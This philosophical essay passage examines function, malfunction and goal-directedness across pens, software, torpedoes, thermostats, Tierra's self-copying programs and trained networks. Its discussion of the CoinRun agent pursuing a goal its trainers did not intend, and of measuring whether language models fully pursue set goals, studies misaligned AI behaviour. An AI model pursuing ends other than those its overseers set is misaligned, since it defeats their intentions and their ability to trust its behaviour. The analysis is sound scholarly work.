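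The harm also has to be avoidable. A petrol car cannot burn petrol without polluting, so they don't count the pollution as misfunction. They do count a horrible squeal, because we know cars can run without one. They allow that we may judge pollution differently as clean cars become widely available at a similar price.

A single token can misfunction because one of its parts is dysfunctional, as when a failed seal lets carbon monoxide escape from a water heater. A whole type can also misfunction. Floridi and colleagues describe a kitchen range that scorched the floor because it lacked an adequate heat shield. No part had failed, and every range of that model had the same defect, so the remedy was a recall rather than a repair. But a type cannot be dysfunctional, because to be dysfunctional is to fall short of one's type. If every pen of a certain model writes badly, the model is badly designed,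 but each pen writes as well as one can expect from that model.

#### From pens to programs

On their scheme, a software type is a compiled program, and its tokens are the installed copies. One copy can be less reliable than the others only if the hardware fails, and they attribute that fault to the hardware, so software tokens cannot be dysfunctional.

They can't misfunction individually either. In 2008 an update to the online game *EVE Online* used the same file name, boot.ini, as a file the operating system needed to start, and several thousand computers would not start up as a result. This side effect was certainly harmful, but all the copies shared the mistake, so there was no normal copy to make any of them defective by comparison.

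That leaves misfunction of the type, which requires comparing the program with others. Floridi and colleagues imagine a word processor that restarts whenever the user changes from a left-to-right to a right-to-left language and indents the text. If a rival program with the same features doesn't do this, the first program misfunctions. If no rival exists, they think it is enough that somebody could in principle write one to the same requirements. But they doubt that this is a genuine malfunction, because it always comes from an error in design or specification.

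They accept that if software has functions but cannot be dysfunctional, Ruth Millikan was wrong to claim that members of any functional category can be defective.

Floridi and colleagues give the example of a programmer who means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but by mistake writes one that adds them. They hold that, strictly, we should judge each copy as an adding program, and that each copy adds perfectly well. The program still fails a customer who needs to multiply, but they locate that failure in the design, which does not match the specification. If we gave up the specification as a standard and judged programs only by what their code does, no program could ever be wrong.

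#### The reply from practice

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, object that this argument assumes both *complete control*, meaning that engineers fully determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write, and *self-containedness*, meaning that software is a separate unit with everything relevant inside it. They reject both assumptions because software is now too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault, and because many people and processes come between writing a program and running it. A digital artefact's performance can therefore vary in undesirable ways without any hardware failure or design error.

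The point about complete control matters most for blame. An error that no one could have found may still be a design error, but it seems unfair to hold the engineer responsible for it. De Haas and Houkes note that the argument they criticise would give software engineers broader responsibilities than makers of other artefacts have.

The objection to self-containedness casts doubt on the classification itself. Suppose that two shops run identical copies of a booking program. One shop has a slow connection, so its copy resends a request while waiting for an answer and books the customer twice. That copy is less reliable than the other, although neither the shop's computer nor the network is broken. Floridi and colleagues could answer that the designers should have allowed for slow connections. But if a design error can be any circumstance that somebody failed to plan for, the claim that all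 software failures are design errors becomes almost trivial. De Haas (2025), in a short summary also called *Can’t software malfunction?*, adds that there is usually no single clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have anticipated it.

De Haas and Houkes seem to have the stronger argument, at least for programs that depend on networks and on other people's code. Floridi and colleagues are still right that a program doesn't wear out as a starter motor does. But neither side's argument gives the program a purpose of its own, and the booking program that sends its request twice is not trying to fill the diary.

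### A program whose behaviour nobody wrote

The adding program contains a plus sign where there should be a multiplication sign, and a colleague could point to it on the screen. Nobody can point to a fault this way in a trained network, such as the one that played CoinRun. Its behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts during training. Engineers write the procedure and choose the rewards and practice material, but they don't write a rule for what the network will do in each situation. They usually find that out by testing it.

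Parts of the older classification still apply. Two copies of a trained network have the same weights, so neither is a defective version of the other. But we could also treat the training recipe as the type and each trained network as a token. Training usually starts from random numbers, so the same recipe can produce networks that behave differently. One of them might be much less reliable than its makers had reason to expect, and could then count as dysfunctional. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that one can draw the line between type and token elsewhere, depending on the level of description.

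"Design error" still applies loosely to the CoinRun agent, but its trainers chose the practice levels poorly, whereas the programmer with the plus sign wrote the wrong instruction. Complete control was already doubtful for ordinary software and is even less plausible here.

If we applied the reasoning about the adding program strictly, we would judge the network by what its weights make it do. The agent would then be a good program for reaching the end of the level, with nothing wrong with it. That judgment would help the trainers no more than the adding program helped the customer, but it does show how the agent differs from the corkscrew. We might say that a coin collector that ignores coins isn't really a coin collector, much as a privative reading denies that the failed corkscrew is a corkscrew. This leaves only bent metal in the case of the corkscrew, whereas the agent is still something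 that gets past obstacles and reaches the end of the level.

#### Can a wrong end be a side effect?

The definition of misfunction for types fits the CoinRun agent well. Once the coin has moved, the agent typically does something its trainers don't want, which gives them a reason not to use it. The later agent, trained with the coin in more varied places, shows that the behaviour was avoidable. An engineer could reasonably classify the case as misfunction, like that of the kitchen range.

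But "side effect" describes the agent's behavior poorly. If the owner of the range puts a thick tile under it, the tile protects the floor and the range does nothing to overcome it. The agent gets around obstacles, so it is more like a range that turns up its own heat until it burns through the tile. Picking up the coin looks more like the side effect. In training, the agent reached the coin because the coin lay where the agent was going.

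The training levels also show that a system can have a wrong goal without failing at anything. The agent collected the coin on those levels, so it was not malfunctioning by any standard. But moving the coin did not change the agent, so if it was heading for the end of the level afterwards, it was presumably doing so before. The reception phone, by contrast, fails at its job and has no goal.

So whether an artefact has failed doesn't settle whether it has a purpose of its own. We call something a failure by comparing it with a standard, which in all these cases comes from people, whereas saying that it has a goal describes how its behaviour is organised. The table lists these standards.

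| What goes wrong | Example | Standard it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Function loss | A working phone in a skip | None, since the phone could still do its job |
| Dysfunction | A reception phone with no dial tone | What one can justifiably expect of phones of that type |
| Misfunction of a token | A water heater that leaks carbon monoxide through a failed seal | The safe performance of normal heaters of that type |
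| Misfunction of a type | A model of kitchen range that scorches floors | What a comparable design could avoid |
| Design error | A program that adds when it should multiply | The specification |
| Failed improvisation | A phone too light to hold a door | The user's own plan |
| Pursuit of a wrong end | A game agent that runs past the coin | What the trainers intended |

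## Homing torpedoes, thermostats and tests of goal-directed behaviour

If having a goal depends on how a machine's behaviour is organised, we might be able to identify a machine's goals by watching what it does. We could obstruct the machine, see whether it finds another route to the same result, and call that result its goal. We might not need to open the machine up or settle what an agent is.

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces this idea to an anti-aircraft device that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on during the Second World War. The device had to predict from a plane's path where the plane would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then proposed a general way to study both machines and animals by looking only at what goes into them and what comes out.

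### Torpedoes and clocks

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, began with behaviour of every kind and narrowed it down:

- Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only steers energy that comes from the air.
- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event.
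- Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if signals from the goal go on correcting it along the way. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is over before the frog could correct it.
- Teleological behaviour is *predictive* if the object aims at where its goal is going to be. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it.

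A clock is active but not purposeful. People designed it for a purpose, but the orderly movement of its hands is not directed at any final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, turns when its target ship turns. Rosenblueth and colleagues called such machines intrinsically purposeful. In the terms used here, both machines have a function, but only the torpedo has a goal.

The torpedo corrects its course by **negative feedback**, in which the gap between its position and its goal controls its next movement so as to reduce that gap. A toilet cistern works on the same principle, since water runs in until the rising float shuts the valve. *The Things We Do* compares the cistern to a much older device that Ktesibios used to keep the water level constant in the vessel that fed his water clock. So a clock can contain a goal-directed part even if the clock as a whole has no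 goal.

Feedback can also fail through overcorrection. A torpedo that turns too sharply will overshoot, correct too sharply in the other direction, and swing more and more widely until it misses. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) recounts that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients had a similar problem. Rosenblueth named a tremor that often follows injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient tries to drink a glass of water, his hand swings further as the glass nears his mouth, and the water spills. This similarity is good evidence that bodies and machines use similar means of control. But the patient wants to drink even if he never manages it, and his failed movements alone may not reveal what he wants.

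### Richard Taylor's objections

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the phrase "can be interpreted as directed to a goal" was vague. They kept the idea because they thought purpose was plainly real in voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink chooses that action, not a particular series of muscle contractions. The philosopher Richard Taylor noticed that this argument fits poorly with a method that looks only at outward behaviour, because people don't have to watch themselves to know what they are trying to do.

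Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, also objected to the 1943 paper's definitions. He observed that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, a motionless object is behaving whenever other things move around it. A parked car would be behaving whenever traffic passed it. The 1943 paper also described a goal as a "correlation" with another object without explaining the word, which Taylor took to mean simply that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, even a clockwork toy that walks off a table would have a goal, since it ends up in a definite relation to the floor.

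Taylor's more serious worry was that we cannot identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo that misses its target ends up on the seabed. Perhaps we say it was aiming at the ship rather than the seabed only because we know what torpedoes are for. Taylor thought that purposes involve beliefs and desires, although the believer may never have put the belief into words.

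Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to most of their paper. They were now willing to count more things as purposeful, including some passive ones such as a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. They also described a car chasing a man to run him down. They held that an analysis of the car's behaviour would be essentially the same whether a human driver or mechanical controls were steering it, in a passage quoted in *The Things We Do*.

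Their best answer to the worry about human purposes is a case Tugby reports, in which a complex weapon turns out to be disposed to kill targets its designers never intended. Inferring the weapon's goal from its designers' wishes would give the wrong answer, so there must be some other way to identify it. But the reply doesn't explain how to choose between rival descriptions of the same pursuit, since the car might be chasing the man or the phone in his pocket. Taylor accepted that the reply had made their position clearer, but he thought fundamental questions remained.

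### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel later tried to leave less to interpretation by developing a criterion with two parts. A system is **plastic** if it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes, and **persistent** if it changes what it is doing when something blocks its way. A commuter who can get to the station from home or from the dentist's is plastic with respect to the station. If she finds the bridge closed and takes the main road instead, she is also persistent.

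Nagel's formal version applies to a system that tends to be in a particular state. The system is goal-directed if, when a change in one part would by itself take it out of that state, other parts change so as to keep it there or bring it back. In a house with a thermostat, an open window would cool the rooms if the heater did nothing, but the heater comes on. Nagel accepted that goal-directedness comes in degrees, depending on how many such disturbances a system can cope with.

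An experimenter can test what a homing torpedo is aiming at. The torpedo changes course if the ship moves, but not if the seabed does. This gives us a reason to say it was aiming at the ship, even if we don't know what navies want.

#### A marble in a bowl

If you push a marble away from the bottom of a bowl, in any direction, it rolls back. It reaches the same place from many starting points and by many routes, yet few people would say that it is trying to get there.

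One response is to accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree, since it returns to the bottom of the bowl after a push but not after somebody lifts it out. As Tugby points out, this would fit the view that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Rosenblueth and Wiener would have little reason to object, since they already counted the compass needle as goal-directed.

Nagel preferred to exclude the marble by requiring that the parts that do the correcting be independent of what they correct. His example was the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that let in less steam when the engine runs fast and more when it runs slow. If the governor is disconnected, the arms can spin at any speed, whatever the speed of the engine. A marble's tendency to roll back can't be separated in this way from its position on the slope, because the laws of motion fix both at once.

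There is some reason to require independence. A governor can come loose or a thermostat's wire can break, and then the disturbance still occurs but is no longer corrected. A marble in a bowl can't go wrong in this way. This doesn't prove that independence is essential to having a goal, but the requirement does pick out systems in which something has been organised to do the correcting.

#### A search for something that does not exist

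Suppose a chemist spends years looking for an element that doesn't exist. She surely has a goal, but she has no routes to the element to choose between and can get no signals from it to correct her. Taylor raised this sort of difficulty in 1950, and it is a problem for every account on which having a goal means tending to reach it.

An obvious repair is to ask what the system would do if things were different, but this test can fail when the system's goal changes. Tugby considers a dog that is shut in a cave and paws at the door. Even if nobody ever lets it out, we might say that its goal is to leave because it would leave if the door opened. But if there is a hard frost outside, the dog might feel the cold when the door opens and decide to stay. The prediction would then be false, even though the dog did want to get out. Adding "provided that its goal doesn't change" would use the notion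 of a goal to explain what a goal is.

Fred Adams proposed another repair, which is to require that the system contain a representation of its goal. In a thermostat, the position of the dial might represent the target temperature, even if the heater is too weak to reach it. Tugby doubts that a thermostat can represent anything except metaphorically.

The difficulties seem worse for dogs and chemists than for torpedoes. A torpedo in an empty sea would turn towards a ship if one appeared, and it can't decide against turning because of the cold. Engineers can also explain the turn without mentioning goals, by describing how the torpedo's microphones control its rudder. A different problem is that a torpedo that steers by the sound of engines will also chase a loudspeaker that plays the right noise. Hitting the loudspeaker is a failure if the torpedo's goal was a ship, but a success if its goal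 was the noise. Trials with decoys suggest that the goal is the noise, even though the navy wanted the torpedo to hit ships.

#### A thermostat wired backwards

Suppose an electrician wires a thermostat backwards and sets it to 20 degrees. The heater turns on when the room is warmer than 20 degrees and off when it is colder. A room that starts at 21 degrees gets as hot as the heater can make it, and a room that starts at 19 goes cold.

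Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, which corrects a disturbance. A thermostat wired in reverse, so that the heater runs above 20 degrees and switches off below, has positive feedback, which adds to the disturbance. Yet it keeps the room away from 20 degrees from almost any starting temperature, and it changes its output to do so. If a draught cools a hot room to 19, for example, the heater switches off and the room goes on cooling. The thermostat's parts also satisfy Nagel's independence requirement, since one could cut the wire. Avoiding something is an ordinary goal, as when a mouse avoids a cat.

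So the criterion seems to allow that a wiring mistake can produce a goal that nobody set. The goal would be very modest, and the miswired thermostat can still only switch a heater on and off according to the temperature. One may well feel that "it is wired backwards" explains everything and that talk of avoidance adds nothing. Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's approach, the test is whether such talk adds anything to the explanation.

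### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished several ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* towards a chess computer works out what the currents in its circuits will do. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that it will work as its makers intended, and so expects the screen to light up when he presses the switch. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as having beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them. He assumes that the computer wants to win, so he works out its best move and expects it to play that. An opponent has little choice but to take the intentional stance, because nobody could trace the circuits in time.

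Dennett ascribes goals wherever doing so is useful for prediction, so he has a reason to treat the torpedo and the clock differently. Someone who knows which ship the torpedo is targeting can predict roughly where it will end up without knowing its turns in advance. Saying that a clock *wants* to show the right time adds nothing to what we already expect from its design.

But "useful" needs a standard of comparison. The law of gravity predicts a stone's fall better than supposing that the stone wants to be on the ground. Several machine learning groups have therefore tried to make the comparison exact.

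### Agents, devices and altered effects

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two families of explanation for a system's behaviour. The system may be a device, which turns inputs into outputs by some rule, or an agent, which usually takes the best action for some goal and occasionally acts at random. An observer gives each explanation a prior probability, favouring simpler goals, and updates it by Bayes' rule as the system acts. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explains that the result is a probability that the system is an agent rather than a device.

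In an invented example, a mechanical mouse has turned right ten times, and each time there was cheese on the right. The device explanation is that it always turns right, which predicts all ten turns with certainty. The agent explanation is that it wants cheese but makes a mistake one time in ten, which gives the same ten turns a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The evidence favours the device explanation by nearly three to one. If the cheese then moves to the left and the mouse follows, the "always right" rule fails. A more flexible rule, "turn towards the smell", would still fit, though in such a simple setting it is hard to distinguish from wanting cheese. The agent explanation has an advantage in a large maze, where a full list of turns would be much longer than "it wants the cheese".

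Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents* (2023), ask instead whether the system would have behaved differently if its actions had had different effects. Suppose the maze had a moving floor that carried a mouse to the right when it walked left. A real mouse that wanted the cheese would learn to walk the other way, but a toy that always turns right would not. This test can distinguish the mouse from the toy even if the cheese has never moved. It also excludes the marble, which would not start rolling uphill if rolling downhill stopped taking it to the bottom.

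Whether a homing torpedo passes a test of goal-directedness depends on what we include in the system. If a mechanic crosses the rudder cables, the torpedo will steer away from every ship it detects. Nothing in it can adjust to the change, so by itself it seems to fail. But if rudders in general had worked the other way round, its engineers would have connected the steering differently. The torpedo therefore passes if we include the process that produced it, though we may then have detected the engineers' goal rather than the torpedo's. Both answers are defensible, so an investigator has to say which system is being tested.

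MacDermott and colleagues mention practical limits of the method. Somebody has to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them, and the method gives only a yes-or-no answer.

### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues built on Dennett's idea to measure degrees of goal-directedness. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

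The calculation begins with a proposed goal, which they express as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number according to how good it is. A perfect agent would always choose what is best by that rule, but real agents make mistakes. So for each level of success that is possible, they construct a model of an agent that succeeds to exactly that extent and is otherwise as random as it can be. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) They then see which of these models best predicts what the system really does:

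**score = the highest average, over all the models, of ln(probability the model gave to the actual choice) − ln(probability under random guessing)**

If there are several choices to make, one adds up the terms. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, equally often. It has two possible moves, so random guessing gives each a probability of 0.5. Suppose that it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model is one that expects exactly this, and the score is

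**0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19**

A model that gave the mouse a 90% chance of moving towards the cheese would score only about 0.15, because it would assign too little probability to the mouse's mistakes. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves, and one that moves at random scores 0.

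The score doesn't depend on the scale of the utility function, so it makes no difference whether the cheese is worth one point or two. The score is also 0 for any outcome the system cannot influence, so a cockerel's crowing cannot count as directed at making the sun come up, however well it matches the sunrise.

#### The device that always turns right

Suppose now that the cheese is always on the right. A toy that can only turn right goes to the cheese every time, so it scores 0.69, exactly like a mouse that looks for cheese and never makes a mistake. Nothing in the record of their moves distinguishes them, because "go to the cheese" and "go right" describe the same move. Applying the definition to other arrangements gives these scores:

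| Where the cheese is | Mouse that always finds it | Mouse that finds it 80% of the time | Toy that always turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| On the right nine times in ten | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| On either side equally often | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always on the left | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The toy's score falls once the cheese starts to move about, and reaches 0 when the toy finds it only half the time. The last row follows from the definition, though it may look like a mistake. If the cheese is always on the left, the toy always misses it, so one can predict the toy perfectly by supposing that it wants to do as badly as possible. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour for a goal can score as high as the best. They defend this because neither is likely to be an accident, and suggest adding a minus sign for anything that does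 worse than chance, which would give the toy a score of −0.69.

The backwards thermostat raises the same issue. With a suitable choice of moves and outcomes, it could score as high for a steady 20 degrees as a correctly wired one, and only the sign would reveal the fault. The measure reflects how closely a system's behaviour is tied to an outcome, but people still have to decide whether a reliable failure counts as a goal of its own.

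The choice of test conditions is very important because the score describes behaviour only in the settings where it was measured. The CoinRun agent, for example, could have looked strongly directed at the coin on its training levels. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different parts of their world. They suggest that studying how behaviour changes under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help to distinguish true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the observed behaviour.

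#### Easy goals and unknown goals

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a simulated grid of four squares by ten, with a cliff along the top row. The player starts in one top corner and has to reach the other, while a wind sometimes blows it a square closer to the cliff. As they made the player act at random more often, its score on the measure fell towards 0, as it should if the measure works.

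They then made the task easier by enlarging the area that counted as the goal. The best possible player now scored *lower* with respect to that goal. This is odd at first, but if many ways of playing would succeed, success is weaker evidence that anyone was trying. (Someone who hits a barn door with a tennis ball may not have been aiming at it.)

Experimenters can also use the measure to find a goal when nobody has proposed one, by trying many utility functions and keeping the one that best predicts the player's behaviour. When they did this in the easier versions, the score stayed high. The player always took the shortest route, to the nearest squares of the enlarged area, so a narrower goal of reaching only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the goal the experimenters had set. This should worry anyone who looks for independent purposes in this way, because the search found a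 slightly different goal even though the player was doing exactly what the experimenters had rewarded.

A related difficulty is telling a goal from the steps towards it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, it must score at least as high on their measure for the intermediate state as for the outcome. If a mouse can get cheese only by standing in a particular corner, for example, it will seem at least as keen on the corner as on the cheese. The measure therefore cannot show, from that behaviour alone, whether the corner has become an end in itself. To find out, one would have to take the cheese away and see whether the mouse still went to the corner.

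### A thin theory of agency

None of these tests requires a system to have a metabolism, a mind or an ability to respond to reasons, so they could apply to a bacterium, a torpedo or a bank manager. They still rely on a minimal theory of agency, because anyone calculating a score must first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what options it has, and which outcomes to look at.

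These decisions can determine the result. If we describe the marble in its bowl as choosing, at each moment, whether to roll left or right, it always "chooses" the direction that leads down, so it gets the highest possible score for reaching the bottom. We could reject this description because a marble surely doesn't choose anything, but then we would be making a claim about agency before doing the calculation.

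The choice of outcomes matters just as much. The toy that always turns right scores 0.69 for ending up on the right, wherever the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score if the outcome measured is its own actions. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little. A low score can also mislead, because the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

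Even a minimal theory of goal-directed behaviour can exclude discarded phones and stripped hulks, because they do not adjust their behaviour to bring about any outcome. Systems that do adjust their behaviour are harder to classify, because the verdict can depend on which options and boundaries the investigator chooses.

### Whose goal is it?

None of these tests can establish where a goal came from, because goals with different origins can produce the same behaviour. A torpedo that turned round and chased the submarine that fired it would get the same score whether it had picked up the wrong engine noise or the crew had meant it to hit their own submarine.

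Some newer work avoids the question by starting from a goal that somebody has set. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues asked how fully language models use their abilities in pursuit of a given goal. They used smaller tasks to estimate each model's abilities, then compared that estimate with its performance on a larger task that required them. Most models fell short of what they were capable of. This helps separate a lack of effort from a lack of skill, but a model that was fully pursuing some other goal might have appeared to lack effort.

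Varying a system's instructions could help show where its goal comes from. MacDermott and colleagues point out that some systems take an instruction as part of their input, and that a measurement must include the instruction to show how goal-directed these systems are. For example, a user might tell a robot which block to fetch. If it fetches the red block when told "red" and the blue block when told "blue", the user is evidently setting the goal. If it always fetches the red one, the goal doesn't come from the user's instruction, but it may still have come from the designers, who perhaps built the robot to fetch red blocks whatever the user says.

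Nahas raises a more basic objection, that a goal has to belong to someone and the tradition that began in 1943 left out the agent who has the goal and stands to benefit if things go well. On his view, a torpedo's purpose comes from the people who make and use it, so comparing an animal to a torpedo cannot explain what it is for the animal to have a purpose. He looks instead to living things, each of which pursues a way of life.

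He is probably right about functions, since a torpedo is *for* sinking ships only because people want it to sink them. Its goal is less clearly borrowed in the same sense. Like the island plant, the torpedo would carry on without the people who set its goal, because its steering depends on how its parts now work. But the torpedo has no stake in the outcome. It will be destroyed if it succeeds, and it does nothing to prevent that. This raises the question of whether a machine that did keep itself going would have a goal that was more its own.

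## Self-copying programs and systems that maintain themselves

Living things, unlike torpedoes, maintain themselves and leave offspring that do the same, which may be why their purposes seem to be their own. The biologist Thomas Ray tried to give computer programs some of these features. He put a short self-copying program in a computer's memory, made the copying slightly unreliable, and waited to see which of the resulting programs would last. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) hoped that this system, Tierra, would evolve processes he had neither designed nor foreseen.

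### Ray's programs

Tierra is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, has room for about 60,000 instructions, and each program takes up a block of it. The programs take short turns on the processor. Once they fill about 80% of the soup, a routine called the reaper starts removing them, roughly oldest first, though it removes error-prone programs sooner. The system also changes bits at random throughout the soup and introduces copying errors, usually changing about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Programs can read and run each other's instructions, but they can't overwrite each other's blocks.

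Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, the *ancestor*. It finds markers at its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves an empty block of that length. It then calls a routine in its own code that copies the whole program into the new block, one instruction at a time. It releases the copy, which starts to run by itself, and begins making another. The reaper starts operating once there are about 375 programs of this length.

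The markers are patterns of four binary digits. The copying routine begins with 1100 and the program ends with 1110, so a change of one digit can turn one marker into the other. A program with this error identifies the start of its copying routine as its own end. It calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only the first 45, so its offspring has no copying routine.

This offspring cannot reproduce by itself. But when it calls a copying routine, Tierra searches nearby memory for the right marker, and the search can extend into a neighbour's block. If a full-length program is within range (usually 200 to 400 instructions), the short program uses that program's routine to copy itself. Ray called these short programs parasites. They do their hosts no direct harm, but they compete with them for space and processor time. They usually appeared within the first few million instructions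 of a run.

Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, describes what evolved after that:

| Length | Ray's name | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Runs its own copying routine |
| 45 | Parasite | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Immune host | Runs its own routine, and 45-instruction parasites die out around it |
| 51 | Parasite | Manages to live alongside immune hosts |
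| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Runs its own routine, and also takes over the processors of parasites |
| 61 | Social hyper-parasite | Can copy itself only with similar programs next to it |
| 27 | Cheater | Sits between cooperating programs and intercepts control as it passes from one to the other |

When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine loads the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor instead of returning control to the parasite. From then on, that processor copies the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," Ray told the Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine.

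### Is copying their purpose?

Ray wrote the ancestor to copy itself and gave it no other task, so copying is a function he set. Nobody planned for a program to copy itself using a neighbour's routine, but that is only a new way to perform the same function.

It is also doubtful that the programs have goals. A parasite has a little plasticity, since it can use a host on either side and at various distances, although Tierra's operating system does the searching. The parasite has no persistence, because if no host is within range, the system records an error and skips the call, and nothing in the parasite switches to another method.

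A line of parasites can look more determined than any one of them, even though no program changes its approach after a failure. For long periods immune hosts dominated the soup and parasites kept appearing and failing, until some parasites of 51 instructions overcame the immunity. Errors had produced many slightly different programs, and one of them happened to work. When Ray tested fourteen other parasites of that length against an immune host, all of them failed.

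### Functions from selection

Even if the programs have no goals, their parts may have functions that nobody gave them. According to the **selected-effects theory**, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it, not the noise, helped animals with hearts leave offspring. A heart that has stopped pumping still has that function, because its ancestry has not changed, so the theory can count it as malfunctioning.

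Theorists of this kind think a trait's function should explain why the trait exists. Justin Garson gives the example of zebra stripes, which some biologists think have the function of deterring biting flies. If they are right, zebras have stripes today partly because earlier zebras with stripes suffered less from flies. The stripes could acquire this function without anyone designing them or any zebra wanting them.

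The hyper-parasite's capture of processors fits the same pattern. The first program to reload a parasite's processor did so by accident, and on this theory the reloading had no function at that point. Its descendants then spread, presumably because the parasites' processors were copying them, and reloading acquired the function of capturing processors. This explanation involves no designer or agent. The programs need not perceive or want anything, and selection is just the fact that some of them leave more copies than others.

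Ray did influence what selection favoured through the way he divided processor time. When every program gets an equal turn, short programs have an advantage because they finish a copy sooner. The *Messenger* reports that the shortest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. When Ray gave long programs more than their share of time, one run produced programs of over 23,000 instructions. He did not choose any of the tricks that evolved under these pressures, and he contrasts this with simulations in which the experimenter defines success in advance.

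The parasites also show that a new function need not come from a new ability. A 45-instruction parasite has lost the ability to copy itself without help and has gained no other ability in its place. It searches beyond its own block for a copy routine, which the ancestor would also have done if it had not found its own routine first.

### The gas leak

The selected-effects theory grew out of a simpler view that Larry Wright put forward in the 1970s. Under his definition, which does not mention selection or ancestry, the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of its being there.

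In 1976, Christopher Boorse objected to Wright's definition of function with the example of a scientist whose rubber gas hose springs a leak. The scientist notices the leak, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can fix it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. By Wright's definition, releasing gas is the leak's function, which is absurd. The example is a problem for the view that a thing has a purpose if it persists because of its effects.

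Ruth Millikan avoids this problem by attributing functions only to things that descend, through some form of copying, from earlier things of the same kind. This rules out the leak, which has no ancestors, but not Tierra's programs.

This reply works for Boorse's leak, but it may not work for leaks that reproduce. In a building full of rubber hoses, gas from one crack might rot the neighbouring hoses and produce similar cracks. The cracks that release the most gas would keep repairmen away longest and spread furthest. After a few generations, the theory seems to imply that the cracks' function is to keep repairmen away. This is less absurd than the original example, since one might come to think of such cracks as a kind of mould. Some real genes spread in a way that is nearly as odd, by sabotaging sperm that carry a rival version. The sabotage explains why these genes are common, but biologists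 do not usually call it their function.

In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru therefore also requires the effect to contribute to a state that the thing's originators tend to reach by adjusting to circumstances, as a homing pigeon adjusts its course to get home. This condition excludes the spreading cracks, because nothing that adjusts itself in this way produced them. It may also rule out functions in the Tierran programs, because each of them originates from another program that hardly adjusts to anything.

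### Parts that keep one another going

Another objection to the selected-effects theory is that it makes functions depend only on the past. Suppose random errors in the soup happened to produce, in a single step, an exact duplicate of an evolved hyper-parasite. The duplicate would capture processors just as well as the original, but on the selected-effects theory this ability would have no function. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, think that identifying a function should help us understand how a system works now.

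Mossio and colleagues start from systems that help to maintain the conditions they need. For example, the heat of a candle flame vaporises wax and draws in fresh air, and the burning wax produces more heat. They call this circular dependence **closure**, and argue that it gives a system a norm of its own, because the system has to behave in a certain way or it will cease to exist. The norm does not depend on what anyone wants from the flame, though someone could object that nothing goes wrong for a flame when it goes out.

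For its parts to have functions, a system must also be **differentiated**, which means that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways. The **organisational account** therefore sets three conditions for a trait to have a function:

- The trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
- The system's organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
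- The system is differentiated.

A heart meets all three conditions. It keeps the animal alive by pumping blood, the animal's body built it and feeds it, and the body has many other organs that do different things. Oxygen also helps keep the animal alive, but the animal does not produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful rather than functional. Boorse's leak does not meet the conditions because no self-maintaining system produced it and it does not help maintain one.

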